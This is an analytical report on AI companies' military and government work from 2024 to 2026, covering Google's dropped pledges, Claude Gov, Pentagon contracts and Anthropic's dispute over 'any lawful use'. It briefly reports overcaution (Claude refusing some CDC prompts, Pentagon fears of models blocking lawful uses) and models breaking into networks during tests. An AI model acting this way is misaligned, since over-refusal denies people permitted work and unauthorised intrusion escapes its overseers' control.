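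Kaplan's main selling point was that governments can download Llama and run it without passing sensitive data through another company. They can train it on their own secret information, host it at different levels of classification and install it on devices in the field. This is an advantage for a European defence ministry that does not want an American company reading its requests, but it also makes the licence difficult to enforce, because Meta will know little about what the ministry does with the model.

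Kaplan described the expansion as step by step and wrote that Meta would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government". He gave no criteria of Meta's own, such as a country's record in war or its surveillance laws. The list so far follows American alliances. The armed forces of India and Brazil are not on it and remain under the ban. Galvin (2025) reported the move for Euronews as part of a push to develop advanced AI for national security. A more sceptical writer at the trade publication Social Media Today felt that Facebook had gone "a little too fast" from being a suspected channel for foreign manipulation to supplying armies, and noted that Meta was also developing military headsets with Anduril.

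### Google replaces its pledges

Google made the broadest change of the three. On 4 February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, presented the new principles in the blog post *Responsible AI* the same day. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the list had still been online on 30 January.

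| Subject | Pledge of 2018 | Position from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI mainly meant to injure people or directly help to injure them | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | No tools that breach "internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
| Overall harm | No AI likely to cause it, but Google could accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google assesses whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
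| International law and human rights | No AI with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles | Work should "stay consistent with" those principles |

The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", along with testing, monitoring and safeguards against harmful outcomes. It does not define "appropriate", which is equally open to interpretation in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

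Google kept softer versions of its commitments to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. In 2018 it had applied that weighing to its AI work generally, but had ruled out weapons, and surveillance that breached international norms, whatever the benefits. Since 2025 it has been free to weigh the benefits and risks of those projects too.

If an army had asked Google to build software for guiding a missile to a moving truck, the 2018 pledge would have required Google to decline, because the software's purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so. Under the new principles, Google can weigh such a request. International law does not automatically rule it out, since armies may lawfully fire missiles at military targets. Google could still conclude that a tool for following every phone in a city conflicts with its principles, because human rights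 law protects privacy, but it no longer has a pledge that names surveillance.

Manyika and Hassabis added that Google would consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology. A standard Gemini model sold through Google's cloud would presumably face an easier review than a system built for one army. This distinction makes sense if Google's responsibility depends on how much it contributes, but it may allow a lot of military work because a standard model can now do much of what an army once had to commission.

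### The argument that democracies should lead

Manyika and Hassabis gave three reasons for revising the principles. Since 2018, AI had grown from a research subject into a general technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that gave companies common rules to consult. Countries were also now competing for leadership in AI. The two executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

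The growth of general-purpose AI is a good reason to clarify the old pledge, because it was unclear whether the pledge covered a chatbot that an army uses for many purposes, most of them harmless. But this does not explain why Google dropped the pledge for systems that are plainly weapons. The shared frameworks could replace what Google removed only if they set equally definite limits on weapons and surveillance, and the post does not cite any such limits.

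The argument about democracies is stronger. If the few companies that build the best models refuse to work with democratic armed forces while Chinese companies work with China's, the democracies could become weaker, which might harm the values that Google's employees wanted to protect in 2018. Someone who accepts this has a reason to supply even weapons to a democratic government.

That does not mean Google had to remove both pledges for everyone, since it could have made an exception for democratic governments, much as Meta had done three months earlier. The new principles do not restrict military work to democracies, though Google might apply such a limit in practice. The argument is weaker still for surveillance, because the old pledge ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms, and a democracy that respects human rights should not need help with that. Manyika and Hassabis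 did not discuss this point in their post or mention that Google had removed the pledges.

### Staff, rights groups and senators respond

Critics objected to the change and to Google's silence about it. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch noted that the blog post did not mention the removal (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They asked why Google had made the change and whether it was already developing weapons or surveillance tools that would have broken the old pledge. They also asked it to consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 principles. When Bloomberg asked about the missing passage, a Google spokesperson replied with the same blog post, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

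Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the president of a union for employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complained that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, carried her comment and a harsher one from Sarah Leah Whitson of the human rights group Democracy for the Arab World Now, who called Google a "corporate war machine". Whitson assumed that Google would build weapons, but the new principles only permit this and include no plan to do so. Koul's complaint is easier to support, because Google had adopted the pledges after thousands of employees protested, and it dropped them without asking those employees.

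The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made a narrower criticism. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) cited WIRED's reporting that the vague new language would leave Google free to pursue sensitive uses, including military weapons and surveillance. This seems correct. An outsider could have pointed to a missile guidance contract as a breach of the 2018 pledge. Under the 2025 principles, they would have to show that Google had misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, usually without knowing which ones it had considered.

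Some coverage linked the change to politics. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stressed that it came weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai had attended, and Common Dreams added that Google had given $1 million to the inaugural committee. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits Google's, since competition with China had been intensifying for years.

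Google has kept the new principles, and wrote in its report on responsible AI a year later that they continued to guide its work (Google, 2026). By May 2026 employees were protesting against the company's classified agreement with the Pentagon, and Fortune (2026) listed the removal of the pledges among the steps that had led to that point. These employees could no longer hold Google to the written promise on weapons that protesters had won in 2018.

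## Defence partnerships, government models and Pentagon contracts, November 2024 to December 2025

The new rules allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to take on military work, but the companies also needed access to the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon keeps secret files on accredited networks, and neither company had radars or drones to connect its models to. In late 2024 both found defence contractors that could supply what they lacked.

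### Partnerships with Palantir and Anduril

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on Amazon's cloud. The Claude 3 and 3.5 models ran inside Palantir's AI Platform, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for cloud systems with information classified up to secret. Palantir said it was the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

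The companies expected agencies to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make better decisions under time pressure while "preserving their decision-making authorities". That promise rules out very little. An officer would keep the authority to decide even if Claude reduced ten thousand intercepted messages to a list of five suspects and the officer approved it in a minute, although Claude would have made most of the selection.

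Neither company mentioned Anthropic's usage policy, or the exceptions to it that Anthropic had begun granting in June, in the announcement. An agency that used Claude through Palantir presumably still had to follow the policy or the terms of an exception, but the companies did not explain who would check that it did.

The partnership gave Anthropic a long head start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had used its relationship with Amazon, one of its investors, to become the first company with a place in classified systems. In March 2026, Anthropic told a court that Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

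On 4 December 2024, Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and military software, announced that it would work with OpenAI on defences against drones (Anduril, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push into defence up to then.

A base under drone attack receives data from many sensors, and an operator may have only seconds to tell whether a dot on the screen is a bird, a hobby drone or a weapon. Anduril's Lattice software already connects such data. OpenAI's models, trained on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, would condense it to reduce the operator's workload, though the companies committed only to "explore" this. They did not disclose the financial terms, but Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) suggested a link to a new $100 million Pentagon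 contract that Anduril had won for merging battlefield data.

This work did not obviously comply with OpenAI's own rules on weapons and property, since a system that shoots down drones is a weapon and destroys property. OpenAI could reply that its models only inform the operator, who then uses somebody else's weapon. Lucy Suchman had called this distinction disingenuous in January. Still, few military uses are easier to defend, since a drone has nobody aboard and may be about to kill people on the ground. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stressed the protection of US military personnel.

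The scope was also a little wider than drones. The companies said the work would focus on drones, but they also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning ordinary aircraft, among the threats that allied forces face, and they did not rule out covering them. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of gaps in air defence around the world. If the same software helps an operator decide whether a helicopter is hostile, the crew's lives depend on the answer. The companies promised "robust oversight" but did not say who would carry it out.

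### ChatGPT Gov and Claude Gov

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both released government models, which are versions of a model trained, configured or hosted for government users. Despite their similar names, the two products differed in kind. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov changed where the software ran, while Anthropic's Claude Gov had different model behaviour.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025. OpenAI normally runs ChatGPT itself, and customers log in to it. Felipe Millon, OpenAI's government sales lead, told GovCIO Media that OpenAI instead gave the agency ChatGPT Gov in a container, a software package that the agency installed in its own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agency could then rely on its existing security controls there, which shortened the approval process. ChatGPT Gov ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) made its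 use subject to the ordinary usage policies. An officer who asked it to rank buildings for bombing would therefore have broken the same rule as a member of the public, and would probably have got the same refusal.

Much of the government use that OpenAI described was routine. It reported that since the start of 2024, more than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent more than 18 million messages to ChatGPT. The Air Force Research Laboratory used ChatGPT for administration and basic coding, and Minnesota's translation office used it to translate. But OpenAI was also looking at moving ChatGPT Gov to the parts of Azure that hold classified data.

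Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, when national security agencies were already using it. Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Caution makes sense for an ordinary model, because a user who pastes in a report stamped "secret" could be an analyst at work or someone without clearance who has a leaked file. Anthropic gave access to Claude Gov only to people who work in classified environments, where it is usually safe to assume that the user has clearance.

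Anthropic has published little about how it trained these models. It used feedback from the agencies to build them, and in its court complaint it referred to a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. The training was also meant to improve Claude's grasp of intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages that matter to the agencies. Anthropic did not describe the examples or explain how it taught the model to accept a secret report without making it more willing to accept other things.

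The change may have been broader than the announcement implied, since the complaint also mentions fewer refusals on military operations and threat analysis. A request to plan a raid raises questions about the raid itself, whereas a request to summarise a secret budget raises the question of whether the reader has clearance.

Anthropic also wrote that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. This is reassuring about the procedure, but Anthropic published neither the scores nor the pass marks with the announcement. The same test could require a different pass mark for Claude Gov. If a test measured how often a model helps to plan an ambush, for example, a model built to support military operations should help more often than the public version. An Anthropic representative told Gizmodo that the service also had a "High" authorisation under FedRAMP, the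 federal security programme for cloud services. FedRAMP covers data protection, not which requests the model refuses.

Some safeguards remained. The contracts still restricted what agencies could do with the models, and Anthropic later told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. An Anthropic official also told DefenseScoop, a trade publication, in the summer of 2025 that the company kept the model's weights. The Pentagon therefore had to go to the developer for a more compliant model. It later asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), though OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

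### The four contracts of July 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic worked with the Pentagon mainly through other companies. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced direct awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received its award first, as DefenseScoop reported in June. The contracts ran for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). They were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision.

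The Pentagon may have spent far less than the ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, about one per cent of the ceiling, though that figure may not include later orders. Even the full ceiling amount would have been small for companies of this size, so the contracts probably mattered to them more as a way into the department than as income.

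The Pentagon did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI used the occasion to launch a product line called Grok for Government. The company's chatbot had recently produced a series of antisemitic comments after an update and called itself "MechaHitler".

The public learned little more until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents and later amendments. The outlet had obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

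**Information sharing.** Under each contract, the company could receive test data based on military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its missions and threats. In return, the company would report on how well its models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would take place in classified settings.

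The Pentagon's briefings were meant "to inform development / release of technologies". A developer that learns in a secret briefing that the army struggles to read damaged satellite images might train its next model to do this better, and the skill could end up in the version that everyone uses, without the public knowing why. The feedback on strategy creates a conflict of interest, because a company advising the Pentagon on how to adopt AI also hopes to sell it AI. The Pentagon can hardly avoid this if it wants advice from the people who build the models, but it could compare that advice with advice from people who have nothing to sell.

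**Tabletop exercises.** Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis. Google was also to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI. The Intercept did not report any of the exercises' scenarios. An exercise about a model that gives a commander false information could make the military more careful, while one about speeding up air strikes could make it less careful.

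**Risk forecasting.** The companies also agreed to predict the dangers of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that this lets companies judge their own products. Khlaaf thinks their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

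Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but a developer usually knows more than anyone else about a model it has not yet released, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask. The forecasts become a problem if they replace independent tests, and there was some reason to worry about that in 2025. For its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four models before the awards. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but would not elaborate.

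Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the official should have promised to work closely with the companies on testing. He was happy for staff to experiment, but wanted evidence that a model was reliable before anyone used it in operations. Khlaaf was more worried about the experiments, because someone might be able to extract secret data from a model that the military had trained on it. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office.

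The Pentagon hoped that the exchanges would help refine the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI and military conflict, thought that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier contracts, which covered autonomous systems, cast doubt on the red lines both companies later announced.

Goodfriend's inference seems too strong. Autonomous systems include self-driving supply trucks and programs that repair computer networks, and the companies could work on these while still refusing to build weapons that choose their own targets. But the quoted wording could also cover weapons. Anthropic says the department had earlier agreed to the company's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. If so, other terms must have limited what the contract's broad language allowed Claude to do.

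The redacted parts of the contracts probably contain most of what would resolve these questions. The Pentagon added new deliverables as the project went on, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The readable text shows that the companies would hold seminars, but not what they had to build under the later versions. Goodfriend spoke of engineers helping to build AI for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language that The Intercept quoted points to close cooperation on warfighting and intelligence, but does not describe a targeting product. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

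### Nominal prices for civilian agencies

Weeks after the Pentagon awards, the same companies began offering their models to the rest of the federal government for almost nothing. On 6 August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and presented the deal as the first of its kind (GSA, 2025). Six days later, Anthropic offered Claude on similar terms to all three branches of government for up to a year (GSA, 2025). In September, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, with a team of engineers to help install it (GSA, 2025).

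Anthropic's offer included Claude for Government, a service for sensitive but unclassified work. Despite the similar name, it did not include Claude Gov, a separate model that refuses fewer requests.

The $1 price is best understood as an introductory offer. Once staff have built their routines around a model, an agency will find it harder to drop when the price goes up. The current price list, in GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence"), supports this reading. By late November 2026 it no longer included a $1 deal from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI offered 50% off the price of tokens and Anthropic 40%, so an agency's bill now grows with its workload. Google's Gemini, at $0.47 per agency, and Grok still had nominal prices that expire in early 2027.

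### Law enforcement agencies and Anthropic's surveillance limits

When Anthropic joined the GSA's list of approved suppliers in 2025, it cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited national security work. Some officials soon saw the policies as a defect. In mid-September, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on the news site Semafor that the company had recently turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said Anthropic would not make an exception for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

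The refusals were awkward for the contractors because, according to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic's early success with classified systems had therefore made its restrictions matter more, since agencies could not always switch to a more permissive supplier.

The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, according to its politics. The report gave no example of a customer that Anthropic had treated more leniently. Anthropic's 2023 policy had already barred most law enforcement uses before the Trump administration took office, so the company is unlikely to have written the rule to frustrate this government, though it may still have applied it unevenly in 2025.

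Their complaint about vague wording was better founded. Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that authorised monitoring is allowed. Read literally, Anthropic's rule against tracking people without their consent would stop an FBI agent with a warrant from using Claude to trace a kidnapper's phone.

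Anthropic had treated legal authority as a large part of the justification for its intelligence agency exceptions, but it did not do so for domestic police work. One could defend the difference on the grounds that police and immigration agencies can jail or deport the people they watch, and that US law lets agencies buy a great deal of data about residents without a warrant. But those grounds alone hardly justify a rule that takes no account of warrants, because a judge's warrant is a stronger check than most foreign intelligence collection gets. Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor.

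Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, which an agency can buy without worrying about whether it may use Excel to track weapons or pencils. People in government contracting generally frown on suppliers that pick and choose among uses, which explains why the officials were annoyed. The comparison is weaker for surveillance, because Claude can read a million messages and draw up a list of suspects, while Excel only stores a list that somebody else has drawn up. A supplier whose product does part of the investigating has more reason to care about the investigation and about the innocent people the model flags by mistake.

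Gizmodo sided with Anthropic and read the complaint as a sign that the government was trying to automate widespread surveillance of its own residents. That goes further than the evidence, because the officials did not describe the refused requests in any detail. A contractor might have wanted to track protesters or sort one suspect's phone records.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about AI regulation as well as surveillance. The company had opposed a proposed federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and it had just backed an AI safety bill in California. That autumn David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of trying to manipulate the government with "fearmongering", according to a later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is hard to say how much of the administration's irritation came from the refused contracts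 and how much from the lobbying.

### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

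The platform started with unclassified work. The War Department (2025) certified its tools at Impact Level 5, one level below Palantir's environment, and Google Cloud described its product as a service for unclassified business. But Michael listed the three main uses as organisational tasks, intelligence and warfighting, and he wanted staff to learn what they could do with the models and then take them to higher classification levels.

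Seven years after deciding to leave Project Maven, Google supplied the first model on the military's main AI platform. It probably did not need to drop its pledges for most of this work, since tasks like drafting personnel forms do not involve weapons. The pledges would have mattered more for warfighting uses, especially if an officer asked Gemini to help plan an attack.

The department told its staff that Gemini could check its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (invented facts). The department gave no figures to support this claim. A web search can correct an error about the range of a well-known missile, but will not help much with questions about an army unit's own records.

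ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform later, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department intended its version of ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Anthropic had been negotiating since the autumn to put Claude on GenAI.mil as well. According to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon asked the company during those talks to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it largely agreed, but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or mass surveillance of Americans. By the end of the year, the Pentagon had extended the demand from GenAI.mil to every use of Claude, including uses under existing contracts.

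## The Pentagon demands any lawful use and Anthropic refuses, January to March 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand on Anthropic to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. He wrote in a strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Officials also called this standard "all lawful purposes" or "all lawful uses".

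A supplier that accepts the clause relies on the law to limit how its product is used, and Hegseth did not spell out what the law permits. In the same memo, he told Under Secretary Emil Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive "non-statutory requirements". He did not mention the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it is not a statute, so a supplier could not count on it staying the same.

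Hegseth's main reason was speed. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite behave as intended. He gave no example of a usage policy that had delayed a military project. But one of the seven projects he listed would build AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it, so Anthropic's limits could well have hindered that project.

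### What Anthropic agreed to drop

Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits, as Constantin (2026) reported for the technology site The Next Web. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest summary and separates undisputed facts from disputed ones.

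By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not its two red lines on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The court did not list the restrictions that Anthropic gave up, but Michael has described some of those he found when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in 2025. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael complained of "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on battlefield management and on defence against missile attack. If he remembers the contract correctly, Anthropic conceded a great deal, because the only two exceptions it kept do not forbid battlefield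 management in general. His description fits the contract he wanted to replace much better than the one Anthropic was offering by February.

The talks moved slowly at first, partly because Amodei fell ill in December. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Michael wrote on 14 January to restart them. In one email he cited "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the department's "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei replied to the department in detail on 15 January. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in operations.

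A month later they still disagreed over the drafting. On 15 February, Amodei told Michael in an email that some of Anthropic's intent may have got lost "in the back and forth on legal language". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening of that email.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attested that the private talks stayed "cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not dispute this in his declarations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Both sides were less polite in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In February, Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to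 the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Michael's basic argument was that suppliers should not decide how the military uses their products. In the podcast interview, he said that when the Pentagon buys an aircraft from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell it where to fly. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) anonymously that Michael wanted the government to have the final say on how the military uses the technology.

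The comparison with aircraft is good but incomplete. Manufacturers tell air forces how fast a plane can safely fly and how much it can carry, and Anthropic presented its limit on weapons as a similar warning about reliability. But a commander can choose to exceed a plane's recommended limits in an emergency. Under a contract that forbids a use, the commander doesn't have that choice, even when the alternative is worse.

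Michael tested this with hypothetical cases at a meeting on 4 December. He recalled asking about a swarm of drones attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep. AI would tell the real drones from decoys and aim a laser at the real ones. Anthropic's team thought they could work something out. He then asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to shoot down, and by his account the reply was to call Anthropic. He said 20 people heard the exchange and that former soldiers in the room were furious.

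*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported this exchange in February. Michael also described it in a sworn declaration, saying the Pentagon would have had to phone Anthropic "in real time" for an exception to a red line. By Michael's account, Anthropic later denied saying it. The District Court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

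If Michael's account is accurate, he was right to reject the idea, because nobody should have to call a software company during a missile attack. The case justifies a missile defence exception in the contract, but it does not show that the Pentagon needed permission for every lawful use. The example also exposed an ambiguity in Anthropic's restriction on "lethal autonomous warfare", which might not cover an interceptor that destroys an unmanned missile and kills nobody. Amodei's public definition of a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without a human, probably would cover it.

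An unnamed senior administration official made a similar complaint about vague categories in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official said that there was a large grey area around both red lines, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. The official was also unhappy that Anthropic had asked about Claude's use in a raid in Venezuela.

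The second worry had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, though, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The court found that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

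The blogger CDR Salamander, a former planner at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that allied governments attached to their troops in Afghanistan. In one example, a district has 2,500 allied soldiers but a commander can send only 100 of them into combat. This comparison is better than the aircraft one because it includes the difficulty of remembering each supplier's exceptions while planning under pressure. It also shows that armies work with partners who refuse certain missions. The difficulty of working with Anthropic's two exceptions would depend mostly on how clearly the parties define them.

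The Pentagon was not ready to switch to another company's model. Michael said the military was "single-threaded" on Anthropic and needed time to bring in others, and the official who spoke to Axios conceded that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. This dependence made a refusal by Anthropic more worrying for the military than it would have been if several equally good models had been available. It also gave the Pentagon a reason to press Anthropic for different terms instead of ending the contract.

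### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and other officials on Tuesday 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

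Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would stop working with the company, designate it a supply chain risk, and prevent it from partnering with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with the department. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

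These threats differed greatly in severity. Any customer may end a contract when it dislikes the terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supply chain risk designation would also hurt Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Using the Defense Production Act would have forced the company to do work it objected to.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, defended the demand in a post on Thursday 26 February, quoted by Fortune (2026). He wrote that the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", without detailing what those were, and that this would keep Anthropic from endangering important operations. He added that no company would "dictate the terms" on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. Parnell's position has the advantage of simplicity, since a soldier following the law would not also have to consult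 a supplier's rules. But it assumes that refusing to supply a tool for one purpose amounts to dictating an operation, which Anthropic denied wanting to do.

Amodei refused later the same day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted to keep serving the department with the two limits in place and promised to keep the models available during any transition to another supplier. As far as he knew, neither limit had slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

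Amodei called the threats contradictory, because a designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential to it. The threats don't fully contradict each other, since Hegseth offered them as alternatives and a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But the designation is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a system, and an official who seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force Anthropic to supply more software.

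Michael responded by calling Amodei a liar with a God complex, according to Fortune (2026). In the podcast interview months later, he said that Anthropic had pulled out on the Thursday and, in doing so, had compared President Trump and rival executives to dictators. Amodei's statement that Thursday contains no such comparison. Michael may have been thinking of an internal memo that Amodei wrote the next day, which criticised Trump and OpenAI and leaked the following week.

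### Human oversight and "as appropriate"

Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on weapons than their public statements suggested. Amodei supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and thought even fully autonomous ones might "prove critical for our national defense". He objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons because he thought they were too unreliable, and a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted.

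According to Michael's public account, the Pentagon proposed a contract clause affirming that it would "ensure appropriate human oversight" and "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but the clause ended with the words "as appropriate". In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the clause and reported that Anthropic's lawyers considered those two words an escape hatch. Mowshowitz relied partly on private sources, and he warned that they could be mistaken or lying about some details.

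An unmanned boat patrolling near an enemy coast, for example, might carry an AI that its crew on shore can switch off by radio. The enemy might learn to imitate the signal and disable the boat, so an officer could reasonably decide that an override is not appropriate on this mission. The Pentagon's wording would let the officer remove it without breaking the contract, and the boat might then go on choosing targets with nobody able to stop it.

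The Pentagon had a sensible reason to want some flexibility, and Mowshowitz accepted that protecting an override from an enemy would be a good reason for it. But the lawyers' reading seems right, because the Pentagon would decide when its own promise applied. A narrower exception for hostile interference, with a requirement that a human approve each attack, could have met both concerns. Mowshowitz thought the two sides had probably found acceptable language on weapons by the end.

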